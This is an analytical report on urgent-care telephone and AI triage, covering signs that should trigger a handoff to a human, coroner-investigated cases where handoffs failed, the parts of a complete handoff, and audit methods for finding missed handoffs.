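Whether the patient or someone else calls is more informative. In the same Dutch recordings, someone else called in 67% of cases of heart attack or unstable angina and in 50% of the others. The difference was larger for breathlessness. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Development and internal validation of a diagnostic prediction model for life-threatening events*, found that someone else called for 73.5% of the adults with a life-threatening condition and 46.1% of the rest.

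The table compares these signs as if each were the only trigger for a handoff. The figures follow from the published counts:

| Trigger | Serious cases caught | Other callers handed off | Unneeded handoffs per serious case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry of 5, all callers | 29% | 12% | 8 |
| Worry of 4 or 5, ill children | 44% | 26% | 30 |
| Voiced concern, chest discomfort | 97% | 88% | 8 |
| Someone else calls, chest discomfort | 67% | 50% | 6 |
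| Someone else calls, breathlessness | 73% | 46% | 3 |

The last column depends heavily on how common serious illness is in each group. Handing off every caller with chest discomfort would lead to about nine unneeded handoffs per serious case. Handing off only those who voice concern leads to eight, which is hardly better than using no criterion.

For breathlessness, whether someone else had made the call was alone better at separating life-threatening cases from the rest than the Dutch protocol's questions, which caught only 56% of the life-threatening cases. This may be because some patients are too breathless to talk, and because older people, who are at higher risk, more often have someone call for them. After adjustment for age, sex and symptoms, the odds of a life-threatening condition were still 1.65 times as high when someone else called.

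This criterion is easy to apply consistently, but it doesn't work for small children, who never ring for themselves. Someone calling on a patient's behalf may also be unable to describe the patient's condition. In one of the undertriaged Copenhagen calls, a daughter rang about her father's pain, which she had heard about from her mother. She was not with him, so she couldn't say how he looked or answer new questions about his symptoms.

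### Scores for chest pain

A score combines several weak signs into one number. The Marburg Heart Score gives one point for each of five facts: the patient is a woman of at least 65 or a man of at least 55, has known vascular disease, has pain that gets worse with exercise, cannot reproduce the pain by pressing on the chest, and believes the heart is the cause. INTERCHEST uses similar items, plus a feeling of pressure and the doctor's suspicion that something is seriously wrong. Researchers developed both scores for GPs who see the patient in person.

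To find out whether the scores work by phone, Manten, De Clercq and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, applied them to the records of 1,433 people who had rung a Dutch out-of-hours service about chest pain in 2017. They replaced the doctor's suspicion with the triage assistant's. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, then had triage assistants at the same service ask the extra questions during calls from December 2022 to May 2023. Both studies counted "major events" within six weeks, meaning deaths and conditions that needed urgent hospital treatment:

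| | 2017 calls: events missed, of 235 | 2017 calls: unneeded urgent ratings | 2022–23 calls: events missed, of 36 | 2022–23 calls: unneeded urgent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current protocol | 40 | 691 | 1 | 196 |
| Marburg Heart Score | 42 | 494 | 4 | 176 |
| INTERCHEST | 43 | 460 | 5 | 179 |

In the 2017 calls, the Marburg score would have avoided 197 unneeded urgent ratings but missed two more events, or about 100 ratings avoided for each additional miss. In the later calls, it would have avoided 20 but missed three more events, or about seven for each additional miss. If a miss is fifty times as bad as an unneeded urgent rating, the score would have been worth using in the 2017 calls but not in the later ones. The 2026 study concludes that the scores do not outperform the protocol and that their lower sensitivity limits their use.

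The second study is a weaker test than its design suggests. The assistants completed the questions for only 280 of 1,254 eligible callers (22.3%), about half the share the researchers needed. They also tended to choose the more worrying cases. Of the callers with completed questions, 81% were rated urgent, compared with 62% of the rest. This probably explains why the protocol missed only one event. If assistants ask the extra questions mainly when they already consider a call urgent, few of the protocol's misses can appear in the data. The three or four extra misses could also be due to chance.

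A different weakness of the first study is that nobody had asked the score's questions in 2017, so the researchers searched the records for the answers and treated anything they could not find as absent. The 2026 study also treated unrecorded symptoms as absent, which matters most for its additional analysis of a new version of the Dutch protocol, introduced in October 2024. The new version would have missed 22 of the 36 events, but the assistants had never asked some of its questions, so the misses may be due more to missing answers than to the protocol.

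The extra questions were not part of the triage software, and assistants asked them inconsistently, skipping them in nearly four out of five calls. Software could ask them every time, so assistants would no longer determine which callers get the questions, although users could still leave before answering.

In both studies, about one in 18 callers with a low Marburg score had a major event. That is about 6%, well above the 2% handoff threshold set by the same fifty-to-one ratio. A low score may therefore justify a later appointment, but not closing the case with advice.

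Scores designed for the phone may do better. Spek and colleagues built one for breathlessness from age, sex, calling at night, having someone else call, cough, fever, wheezing and being unable to speak in full sentences. Giving an urgent rating to every caller with an estimated risk of at least 10% would catch 89% of the life-threatening cases, with a specificity of 48%. They have so far tested the score only on the calls they used to build it, with a statistical correction for that overlap, and those calls date from the pandemic.

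### Rules an AI assistant could follow

Each of these signs can become a rule for an assistant. These versions are proposals, and nobody has tested them in this form:

| Sign | What the assistant does | What the rule rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | Asks about every red flag for the complaint and sends the user straight to emergency care if the answer to an emergency sign is "yes" | Known cases and expert opinion |
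| Repeat contact | Asks whether the user has sought help for the same problem before, and hands off with a summary of the earlier advice if the problem is no better | Deaths |
| High worry | Asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and what the user fears most, and does not close the case on a 4 or 5 until it has asked about that fear | A measured link with admission, but low sensitivity |
| Someone asks for another adult | Asks whether the patient is present and able to talk, and treats "too ill to talk" as a red flag | Dutch call recordings |
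| Score | Asks every question, keeps unanswered ones open and uses the result to decide how soon the user needs care | Measured accuracy, with conflicting results |
| Request for a human | Checks for an emergency, then hands off | Judgement |

High worry leads to more questions rather than an immediate handoff because, as a trigger, it produces many false alarms and misses most serious cases. A second contact about a problem that has not improved does trigger a handoff, one contact earlier than under the English third-call rule. The Copenhagen calls suggest that this earlier trigger would catch more of the serious cases, but a developer would have to measure how many harmless cases it also hands off.

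Several rules that each hand off few harmless cases can together hand off many. Suppose an assistant has five triggers, and each hands off 10% of users with harmless problems. If the triggers are independent, the assistant hands off 41% of those users (1 − 0.9⁵). If they all pick out the same people, it hands off only 10%. Real triggers fall somewhere in between. In the Danish calls about children who went to hospital, for example, most of the parents who mentioned a recent contact with a GP or the helpline were also very worried. A developer should therefore measure how many serious and harmless cases each new rule adds to those the existing rules already hand off.

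An explicit request for a human is the simplest trigger to recognise, though none of these studies measured its accuracy. Some people will ask because they dislike talking to software, and each of them takes up a clinician's time. But a user who asks for a person may know something the assistant has not asked about, and a refusal could make them give up. So the assistant should agree without asking for a reason. If it isn't connected to a clinical service, it can at least name one that will answer now and write a summary for the user to read out.

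Many dissatisfied people never ask for a human. Several of the Danish parents whom the helpline advised to stay at home were still worried at the end of the call, and showed it by pausing, sighing or repeating their questions. After William Mead's death, NHS England wanted advisors to make sure that callers felt understood and found the outcome reasonable. An assistant can ask users about both before it closes a case, and offer a human if either answer is no. It can also notice when a user has asked the same question three times.

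## Handoffs that are made but not completed

An assistant can notice every warning sign and still fail the user if no human takes over in time. A failed handoff like this needs a different remedy from a missed one. Better questions and stricter triggers prevent missed handoffs, but they don't help a caller who is already waiting for a clinician, and they can lengthen that caller's wait by sending more people to the same clinician.

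### Oliver Shelley

Oliver Shelley, a healthy 17-year-old, fell ill in the early afternoon of 22 July 2024. His parents rang 999 and told South East Coast Ambulance Service that they feared meningitis. He was vomiting and less conscious than normal, and he had a rash that did not fade under pressure. He died that night of meningococcal septicaemia. The coroner, Henderson (2026), in *The Inquest Touching the Death of Oliver Charles Major Shelley*, gives these times:

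| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:51 | Oliver's parents ring 999 |
| 14:57 | The advisor cannot decide which symptom to put first and asks for support |
| 15:51 | The call ends with the promise of a callback within 20 minutes |
| About 15:55 | His parents, who have driven him themselves, reach the hospital |
| 1 hour 41 minutes later | The service rings back and gets no answer |
| 2 hours 18 minutes later | The service rings again, gets no answer and closes the referral |
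| 23:30 | Oliver dies |

The times do not fit together well. If the call ended at 15:51, the family reached the hospital four minutes later, so either they were on the phone for most of the journey or one of the times is wrong. Henderson also doesn't specify whether the 2 hours 18 minutes run from the end of the call or from the first callback. However the times are read, Oliver was already in hospital when the service first rang back.

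The advisor did recognise the limit. According to NHS England, the advisor asked a senior colleague, who was not a clinician, whether the software had a pathway for meningitis, and then put the case in the queue for a clinician. Under the complex-call rules described earlier, an advisor who cannot identify a main symptom should get a clinician's help immediately. The handoff failed because Oliver's case went into a queue instead of directly to a clinician. It was also undertriage, because he needed an ambulance rather than a phone call.

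Henderson wants the NHS to add a sepsis algorithm to the software. The ambulance service accepted that the advisor had mishandled the call, but its investigation found that advisors struggle when a caller reports several symptoms at once, and that a dedicated algorithm would help them.

NHS England replied in July 2026 that the software already checks for sepsis in many pathways. If the advisor had chosen behaviour change, rash, vomiting or headache, the next questions would have been about everyday activities and the rash, and the answers would have led to a Category 2 ambulance. Checking within many pathways has an advantage over a separate sepsis pathway, which an advisor might open only if somebody already suspected sepsis.

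But NHS England's answer only works if the advisor can choose a symptom, and this advisor could not. The software could offer an option for "several symptoms, none clearly the worst" that leads straight to the questions those pathways share. That might meet Henderson's concern without asking advisors to guess a diagnosis. Neither her proposal nor NHS England's explanation addresses the late callback.

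The ambulance service has made four changes:

- Advisors must involve a clinician earlier when a patient has several symptoms or unclear ones.
- The service has removed any ambiguity about asking for clinical advice, and it encourages staff to ask promptly.
- An "Intelligent Clinical Queue" helps to identify higher-risk patients so that clinicians can review them first.
- Staff get more training and support in recognising when to escalate a case and in raising concerns.

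Three of these changes make advisors more likely to seek help, but only the new queue affects what happens to a case after that. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the target for the service's intelligent call queue is for each clinician to handle 0.1 more calls per hour. Even a small gain in speed can shorten the wait when clinicians are nearly overloaded, but this target does not measure whether they ring back on time.

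Another coroner, Susan Ridge, raised doubts about timing at the same service after Philip Ross died in December 2023. He had fallen at home and waited more than three hours for an ambulance. Epsom and Ewell Times' *Surrey Coroner calls for action over ambulance wait* reports that Ridge was concerned that the service had not shown it was meeting its own time limit for a clinician to review such cases.

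### Two services, two ideas of the same transfer

Adam Hussain died in Nottingham on 16 May 2025 after his appendix burst. *Adam Hussain* (Didcock, 2026), the coroner's report on his death, lists five calls for help over three days. Staff at an urgent treatment centre saw him on the first morning and sent him home with advice to ring back if he got worse. Didcock considers this reasonable because the appendicitis was probably at an early stage. Hussain rang back that afternoon, shivering and breathless, but nobody arranged to examine him.

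By lunchtime on 14 May, he could not walk without falling. NHS 111 sent detailed information to the regional ambulance service, whose staff did not consider it properly. They passed the case to a local urgent care provider without 111's information, and the provider did not recognise how ill he was either. He rang again that evening and collapsed at home the next day. Didcock found that he would probably have survived if someone had examined him on the 14th.

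The ambulance service was transferring some Category 3 calls, which are urgent but not immediately life-threatening, to the provider for assessment by phone. According to Didcock, staff without clinical training were applying criteria that were open to interpretation. Nottingham Emergency Medical Service's *Response to Matters of Concern Regulation 28 Report* (2026), the provider's letter to the coroner, refers to criteria that the two organisations had agreed at the time, but East Midlands Ambulance Service (2026) acknowledges that there is no formal agreement.

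They also disagreed about the provider's role. The provider saw its job as finding alternatives for people who could safely avoid hospital, and it objects that the transfers made its role closer to an ambulance control room's. A clinician who expects patients suited to care at home may be slower to recognise one who is not. The provider also could not tell whether a clinician at 111 had already assessed a caller, although both services agree in principle that such callers should not normally be assessed by telephone again.

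Four months before Adam's death, the same arrangement had failed another patient, whose case Didcock (2026) describes in *Jake Hartwright*. At 09:57 on 16 January 2025, a clinical adviser at 111 requested a Category 3 ambulance for the patient, who had passed out that morning, could not keep fluids down and had a hard stomach. A clinician at the ambulance service read only the "problem" field of the record, cancelled the ambulance and transferred the call. The provider rang him at 10:18, concluded that he had gastroenteritis and closed the case with advice. His heart stopped that afternoon, and he died the next day. His bowel had lost its blood supply. Because this condition is so dangerous, Didcock could not say that the failures had probably contributed to his death.

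Jake got a phone call 21 minutes after the request for an ambulance, much sooner than Oliver's family did. But the person who rang could do no more over the phone than the adviser who had asked for the ambulance. A quick phone call does not complete a handoff that was meant to get the patient examined.

In January 2026, the ambulance service stopped letting staff without clinical training transfer calls. This rule would not have helped Jake, because a clinician transferred his call. The service's clinicians must now also read all the available information and must not transfer calls that a clinician has already assessed. Both of these requirements would have applied to his call. The provider still cannot reliably see which calls a clinician has already assessed, so it cannot check that the ambulance service is not transferring them.

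The ambulance service hopes to bring back manual transfers where appropriate, once staffing is safe. Nottingham and Nottinghamshire Integrated Care Board (2026), which pays for the provider's service, has no plans to do so. Now that the transfers have stopped, patients who could have had suitable care at home may wait for an ambulance crew.

### The parts of a complete handoff

These cases suggest that a handoff needs five parts:

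| Part | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A named receiver | Oliver's case went to a queue, and nobody in particular had to act on it |
| A time limit that somebody enforces | A callback promised within 20 minutes came after 1 hour 41 minutes |
| The facts | The clinician who cancelled Jake's ambulance read one field of his record |
| Interim advice | Families went on waiting for an ambulance after the service had decided not to send one |
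| A fallback | The service closed Oliver's referral after two unanswered calls |

A named receiver is a person or team that has accepted the case. A booked appointment provides both a receiver and a time, but according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), only about 21% of NHS 111 dispositions came with one. The service advised 1.24 million callers to go to a major emergency department and booked a time slot at one for about 280,000. Many of the others will have gone anyway, so a missing appointment is not itself a failed handoff, but it does mean that no one is expecting the patient or will notice if they don't come.

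The time limit for a handoff has to match the danger to the patient. Didcock notes that the target for a Category 2 ambulance is 18 minutes on average. Oliver's family was promised a phone call in about the time an ambulance should have taken to arrive. Even if the call had come on time, it would have been the wrong handoff for a patient with his symptoms.

Sending the whole record does not ensure that the receiver learns the facts. The information about Jake reached the ambulance service, but the clinician did not read most of it. Nottingham Emergency Medical Service also complains of duplicated messages and poor formatting, and wants notes that separate what the caller has, what the caller does not have, the reason for the outcome and the advice already given. An AI assistant could write such a summary in seconds. It should also list the questions that nobody has asked or answered, because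 the receiver could otherwise assume that a symptom is absent when the notes simply don't mention it.

There should be a fallback whether it is the clinician or the patient who fails to respond. If the clinician does not ring, the case should move to someone else or to a more urgent service. If the patient does not answer, the service should try another number or send somebody, since a patient with a suspected blood infection may be too ill to pick up the phone. Oliver was in hospital when the service rang, but the call would also have gone unanswered if he had been unconscious at home.

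A fallback can also send the caller to the wrong place. On 17 March 2020, an advisor on the separate Covid-19 line tried to transfer Dr C, one of the four men whose deaths HSSIB examined. The advisor warned him that the wait could be 40 minutes and promised to return with other options if nobody answered. The advisor returned after 20 minutes, but told him to ring 119, a line for non-clinical questions about Covid-19. His partner rang 111 again, and a clinician called back later that day. The advisor had at least stayed on the line, and so knew immediately that the transfer had failed. When a case is placed in a queue instead, the service has to track how long it has been waiting to notice that a handoff has failed.

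### Whether the first system's duty ends at the transfer

One view, which has good reasons behind it, is that the first system's job ends when it passes the case on. The receiver usually has more skill, and if two services share responsibility, each may assume that the other is watching the patient. An advisor who had to follow every case to its end would have little time for new callers.

A receiver who has overlooked a case cannot notice that it is late. The system that made the handoff has a record of it and of when a response was due, and it is often the one the patient contacts again.

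The Nottingham cases also show how a task can be left undone when several organisations are involved. Didcock complained that the ambulance service did not tell families when it had decided against sending an ambulance. NHS England (2026) agrees that callers should know whether an ambulance is coming, but leaves the wording to local services. It declined to comment on the complaint because NHS 111 and the urgent care provider had spoken to the patient and the ambulance service had not. However, its own guidance allows a clinician at the ambulance service to change the urgency of a call without speaking to the patient, so the organisation that makes the decision may have no contact with the family.

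Under a better rule, the first system's duty would end when the receiver accepts the case. Until then, the first system keeps track of the time and uses the fallback if nobody responds. The receiver is then responsible and has to tell the patient if it cancels the plan or passes the case on again. Under this rule, the ambulance service could not have cancelled Jake's ambulance without telling him.

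The first system could use software to raise an alarm when a callback is overdue, so it would not need a person to watch every case. In an overloaded service, though, the alarm would go off for many patients at once. The fallback then has to be something other than the same queue, such as an ambulance for the most dangerous cases or advice to travel to hospital.

The patient also needs to know how long the wait is. NHS England explains that NHS Pathways does not account for delays, because they vary and do not change what care a patient needs. That is a good reason to leave delays out of the urgency rating, but the caller should still be told about them. Oliver's parents could drive him to hospital, and a realistic estimate would have helped them decide when to leave.

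Dr C's partner also offered to drive when he rang 999 the next evening, but feared infecting others, and the advisor agreed they should wait. The ambulance left an hour later, and Dr C reached hospital almost two and a half hours after the call.

### Advice that keeps people from ringing back

Safety-netting is the interim advice in a handoff and the last protection when a case is not handed off. It works only if patients know what counts as a change and the service responds differently when they make contact again.

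The clinician who assessed Dr C told him to ring 999 if he had "any breathing problems". Dr C had just described laboured breathing that kept him awake, so he already met the condition. A patient told this may reasonably conclude that the clinician means some other kind of breathing problem. Safety-netting should therefore start from the patient's current state, for example: "You are breathless when you lie down. If you become breathless when you sit still, ring 999."

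Adam Hussain understood his safety-netting advice and followed it on the first day. But when he rang back, nobody treated the call as a sign that the earlier plan was not working. HSSIB's adviser found a similar failure in the case of Ali, another of the four men. The clinicians emphasised safety-netting, but the service did not escalate the case enough when Ali and his wife rang again. A repeat call made on safety-netting advice is stronger evidence that the plan is not working than an ordinary repeat call, because the patient has met a condition that a professional set.

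Wording can also stop people from making that second call. Some families told HSSIB that the Covid-19 script about managing the problem at home had put people off calling again, though nobody has measured how many. HSSIB suggested that the NHS review its scripts for language that could deter seriously ill people. HSSIB also found that text messages about positive test results explained the isolation rules but did not say enough about which symptoms to watch for or where to get help.

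East Midlands Ambulance Service has since proposed a text message for callers whose cases it passes to another service. Callers would learn that a clinician will ring back and that they should ring 999 again only if they get worse or develop new symptoms. The message ends with "Do not call back for an ETA", because calls about arrival times tie up lines needed for new emergencies. But the only instruction for someone who has waited three hours without getting worse is not to ring.

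The message also fails to say that no ambulance is coming, although the service wrote it because families did not know this. It even asks them to ring and cancel if they no longer need an ambulance, which suggests that one is still on its way. A clearer message would state that no ambulance is coming at present and give a time by which the clinician should ring and a number to call if that time passes.

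The urgent care provider now has its clinicians open each call by explaining that the ambulance service has asked them to find out whether the patient needs an ambulance. This should clear up the misunderstanding, but only for patients the clinicians reach.

### AI services with clinicians behind them

Some AI services can connect users to a doctor themselves. Counsel Health, which offers a medical information chatbot, advertises a two-minute response time when a physician is needed. If this holds for urgent cases at busy times, it is far better than waiting in a callback queue.

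A fast response does not help users who never ask for it. Counsel Health's chatbot decides whether a user needs a physician, and the user then chooses whether to join a visit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Counsel Health raises $25M series A, rolls out consumer chatbot*. Users can pay $29 for this visit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Counsel Health expands primary AI care model to include lifestyle, chronic conditions*. The price is low for a medical consultation, but it may deter some users who are seriously ill. To know how many of its handoffs fail, a company would have to count the users who were told to see a physician and did not.

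Counsel Health also reports in its marketing that it resolves 96% of issues without escalation or an insurance claim. That figure would include a user who wrongly stayed at home and never made a claim. A high resolution rate can mean that the chatbot handles most problems well, that it hands off too few of them, or that users do not follow its advice to see a doctor.

### AI services without clinicians

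OpenAI has built a different kind of handoff for users at risk of self-harm. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets a user nominate an adult, such as a friend or relative, whom the company may alert. IT Brief New Zealand reports that this person has to accept the invitation within a week. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the case before any alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.

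Of the five parts, the feature has a named receiver who has agreed in advance, which Oliver's family did not have, and it gives the user something to do in the meantime. The time limit is weaker. An hour is long for someone in immediate danger, and it covers only the review, not the time until the contact reads the alert and responds. The contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but gets no details of the conversation. This protects the user's privacy, but the contact has to find out how urgent the situation is. The contact may also be asleep or not know what to do, so the feature can add to a crisis line or an ambulance but cannot replace them.

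Even a chatbot that can only tell the user where to go can supply most of the five parts. Suppose a man writes that his wife has a high fever and is getting confused. "Seek medical attention if symptoms worsen" doesn't tell him whom to contact or by when, and he may think he should wait until she gets worse. The assistant should tell him to ring 999 now, give him three lines to read out and ask him to write back once somebody has taken over. For a less urgent problem, it can tell the user which service to ring, what signs would make it an emergency and when to stop waiting for a callback.

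If he returns and says that nobody has rung, the assistant should treat this as a failed handoff and direct him to a more urgent service, because repeating the original advice would put him back in the same queue. An assistant that can send notifications could also ask him at the agreed time whether he got through. If he didn't reply, the assistant would not know whether his wife was safe, so it should be able to alert somebody else. A general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody to alert, and better wording cannot provide that fallback.

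## How to find the handoffs that were missed

Missed handoffs are harder to find than failed ones. Oliver Shelley's handoff failed, but his case sat in a queue, where anyone who looked could see that the callback was late. After a missed handoff, the case is closed and looks like thousands of correctly closed ones. If an advisor tells a man with a heart attack to take something for indigestion, the record will contain a minor complaint and self-care advice, and nobody will have a reason to reopen it.

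Services also tend to check the cases they hand off. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* requires NHS 111 providers to report how often a clinician changes an initial decision to send a lower-priority ambulance or direct the caller to an emergency treatment centre. Since April 2026, providers have also had to break these changes down by where the callers ended up. For self-care, they must report how many callers got this advice and how many of them got it after speaking to a clinician, but they do not have to report how often the advice was wrong.

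Suppose an AI assistant hands off 2,000 conversations and keeps 10,000. The clinicians who take the handoffs find that 600 were needed and 1,400 were not. Another 150 of the conversations the assistant kept (1.5%) also needed a handoff, but nobody reviews the kept conversations. The assistant has caught 600 of the 750 conversations that needed a handoff, or 80%, yet the only errors its developer can see are unneeded handoffs. If the developer adjusted the assistant using this feedback, it would hand off less often and miss more people, while its visible error rate improved.

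### What each method can find

| Method | What it can find | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random review of kept cases | Misses of every kind, and how common they are | Facts nobody asked about, and rare misses if the sample is small |
| Linkage to hospital records | Patients who went to hospital, across all calls | People who stayed at home, and whether the advice was wrong |
| Incognito test callers | Questions that staff fail to ask | How often real callers have such problems |
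| Repeat contacts | Callers who came back worse | Anyone who went elsewhere, gave up or died |
| Complaints, claims and inquests | How the worst cases went wrong, in detail | Harm that nobody connected with the call, and any rate |

Repeat contacts are easy to search for. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues found the undertriaged Copenhagen calls this way, by matching the helpline's database for 2014 with ambulance and hospital records. They searched for ambulance calls that came within two hours of the helpline's advice and ended in a hospital admission. After they removed psychiatric cases, children's fever fits and calls unrelated to the original complaint, 327 were left, or 0.04% of all calls.

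Doctors who listened to random recordings from the same helpline two years later judged about 4% to 6% of calls to be clearly undertriaged, roughly a hundred times as many. The two methods measure different things, since a doctor can call a decision unsafe even if the patient recovers. The two-hour rule also leaves out patients who drove to hospital, rang for an ambulance after three hours, got a GP to admit them or died at home. It includes some cases that were not missed handoffs, such as a man admitted for social reasons. The rule therefore works well for finding cases to study but poorly for estimating how often handoffs are missed.

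An audit that scores only how well staff communicate would have passed 21 of the 31 calls that Gamst-Jensen and colleagues replayed.

Test calls can expose a question that nobody asked, as the Dutch calls about the boy with the head injury did. Complaints and inquests depend on someone suspecting a mistake. HSSIB began its investigation of the Covid-19 calls because families had raised concerns. According to Wouters and colleagues, missed heart attacks and unstable angina are the most common reason for malpractice claims worldwide. A family is more likely to connect a heart attack with a phone call that morning than a cancer with a call six months earlier.

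### NHS 111 callers who went to hospital anyway

*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber from 2013 to 2017 to emergency department visits within 48 hours. NHS 111 told about three quarters of the callers to look after themselves or to contact a GP, pharmacist or similar service. Of these, 10.5% went to an emergency department. Lewis and colleagues classed 88% of those visits as urgent, and hospitals admitted 37% of the patients.

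*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* quotes these figures, rounding 10.5% to 11%, as if NHS 111 had told all of these people to look after themselves. Some were told to contact primary care, and 8.5% of them went to hospital, compared with 18.2% of the self-care group. But the self-care group includes callers who hung up before they got any advice. Half of the self-care callers who went to hospital arrived within about an hour of the call, so many must have left almost immediately. They probably disagreed with the advice or never heard it, rather than becoming more seriously ill later.

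The 88% is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Lewis and colleagues counted a visit as urgent if the patient needed any investigation, treatment or referral that required a full emergency department, rather than using hospital staff's judgement of urgency. A patient whose scan found nothing wrong could therefore count as urgent.

Hospital admission is a stricter test, and 3.8% of the patients given the less urgent advice were admitted. The true rate of missed handoffs could be higher or lower than that, because some admissions are not the service's mistake and some misses never appear in hospital records.

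Other linkage studies report different figures. In *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, another analysis of NHS 111 calls, only 5% of self-care cases had an emergency department as their next service, though two thirds of all the records did not include the advice. In an Australian study, *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, 7.0% of callers with self-care or other low-urgency advice went to an emergency department or hospital within 24 hours. The studies include different people, follow them for different lengths of time and count different visits, so a service cannot judge itself by comparing its own figure with one of these.

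Researchers also disagree about whose mistake such a visit is. BMJ's *Despite advice to seek alternative options* describes an analysis in which about one in 20 calls to NHS 111 led to an "unnecessary" emergency visit against the service's advice. *Creating a Real-World Linked Research Platform*, about the database Lewis and colleagues used, takes an urgent visit to mean that the advice was insufficient. So a visit counts as the caller's mistake if the hospital does little for the patient, and as the service's mistake if it does a lot.

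A caller who goes to hospital because no GP rang back has had a failed handoff rather than a missed one. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2024) followed 56,102 calls from 2021 in which NHS 111 had sent the caller to primary care. Primary care was the first service to see or speak to the caller in just under half of these cases. In another 38.8%, the records contain no contact with any service for 72 hours. Most of these people may have recovered, but the data cannot distinguish them from those who gave up.

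Linking call records to hospital records is most useful for choosing which calls to listen to. A service can take calls from patients who were advised to care for themselves but were in hospital a day later, mix them with calls from similar patients who were not, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which is which.

### Six in 100,000, or one in seven

Wouters and colleagues checked the diagnoses of callers with chest discomfort and found that 14% of those with a life-threatening condition had been given too low an urgency, even after nurses and GPs had reviewed the Dutch software's advice. They also cite a rate of 0.006% for serious adverse events (unintended events that lead to death or severe harm) at Dutch out-of-hours services, which on its own would make the software seem safe.

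These percentages have different denominators. The 14% is 41 of 285 seriously ill patients, and those 41 are 2% of all 2,023 callers with chest discomfort. That is still more than 300 times 0.006%, but chest discomfort is among the most dangerous reasons to call, and many of the 41 may have had no lasting harm. The gap shows that a count of disasters is a poor measure of how often a service takes a dangerous risk, but it doesn't show that Dutch services hide hundreds of disasters for each one they report.

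*Patient safety in out-of-hours primary care* offers a fairer comparison. In this Dutch study, researchers reviewed patient records and found safety incidents in 2.4% of contacts. The paper compares this with research on daytime practices, where studies that mostly relied on staff reports found rates between 0.005% and 0.8%, and two record reviews found 2.1% and 2.5%. Record reviews also count incidents that harmed nobody, which were the majority in the Dutch study. A service most needs to find these incidents, because it can still correct the cause before someone is harmed.

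### Five calls a month

Each month, South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb), which took the Shelley family's call, audits everyone who triages calls. SECAmb's *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025) sets three audits for staff who perform well. It sets six for new or part-time staff and those with performance problems, or five if the auditors have to work from recordings alone. When auditors can listen live, they do so for most of the calls, and they must take over if they hear an immediate danger to the patient. Live audits can therefore prevent missed handoffs as well as find them. An NHS Pathways call fails its audit if it scores below 86%.

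Such audits can find bad habits, because an advisor who skips questions in most calls will probably do so in one of three. They are much less likely to find a missed handoff. If a share r of kept cases are misses, the chance that n randomly chosen reviews include at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With 1.5% misses, this gives:

| Kept cases reviewed | Chance of including at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7% |
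| 50 | 53% |
| 200 | 95% |

The 7% figure is too high for a monthly audit, because most audited calls are not kept cases. NHS 111 closes about 15% of calls with self-care advice. If the same share of audited calls are kept cases, and 1.5% of those are misses, five random calls have about a 1% chance of including a miss.

But a service that audits five calls a month for each of its 300 staff would review 1,500 calls a month. About 225 of these would have ended in self-care, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of them would be a miss. A large service may therefore already audit enough calls, as long as it marks which ones ended in self-care and analyses them together.

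An assistant may be missing handoffs even if reviewers find none in a random sample of the cases it kept. If 1% of kept cases were misses, a random sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of including none (0.99³⁰⁰). So after 300 reviews without a miss, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. When reviewers find no misses, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of reviews. At a rate of 1%, an assistant that keeps a million cases a year would miss 10,000 handoffs.

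### Reviewing risky cases more heavily

A reviewer who draws cases at random spends most of the time on minor complaints such as sore throats. Dividing the cases the assistant kept into groups by risk, called strata, and reviewing a larger share of the risky ones is more productive. Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues (2021) did this in *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*, using a label that could cover any condition, minor or serious. Operators had classed 756 of 11,622 calls as "unwell for no clear reason", and the researchers audited a random 180 of those, nearly a quarter.

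Suppose the AI assistant's 10,000 kept cases include 1,000 with a known warning sign, such as chest pain, a repeat contact or several "not sure" answers. Reviewers check 300 cases from each group:

| | Risky | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept cases | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Misses found | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Cases that each reviewed case stands for | 3.3 | 30 | |
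| Estimated misses | 60 | 90 | 150 |

Dividing 21 by 600 gives 3.5%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many risky cases. To correct this, the developer multiplies the misses in each group by the number of cases that each sampled case represents. The 18 misses in the risky group become 60 and the three in the other group become 90, so the estimate is 150 misses in 10,000 cases, or 1.5%.

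A simple random sample of 600 would have found about nine misses instead of 21, so the developer has more than twice as many to learn from. But the estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise in this example, because it depends heavily on three misses in the larger group. Reviewing only risky cases would be a mistake, since more than half of all the misses are in the group that looked safe.

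### Reviewers who disagree

All of this assumes that reviewers can recognise a missed handoff. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients*, tested this with 135 Dutch calls about chest discomfort. In 15 of them, the service had missed a heart attack or unstable angina. Fifteen experts listened to the calls without knowing what had happened to the patients. They rated 73.3% of the missed cases as unsafe, compared with 22.5% of the others.

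So the experts could hear that something was wrong without hindsight, but they often disagreed about the same call. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the ratings depend entirely on who is listening.

If reviewers like these checked 1,000 kept cases that included 15 misses, they would flag about 11 of the misses and 222 of the other cases. The apparent rate of misses would be 23% instead of 1.5%. A small change in the reviewers' strictness would also hide any real change in safety. If they flagged 20% of the sound cases instead of 22.5%, the number of flagged cases would fall by about 25, more than the 15 actual misses.

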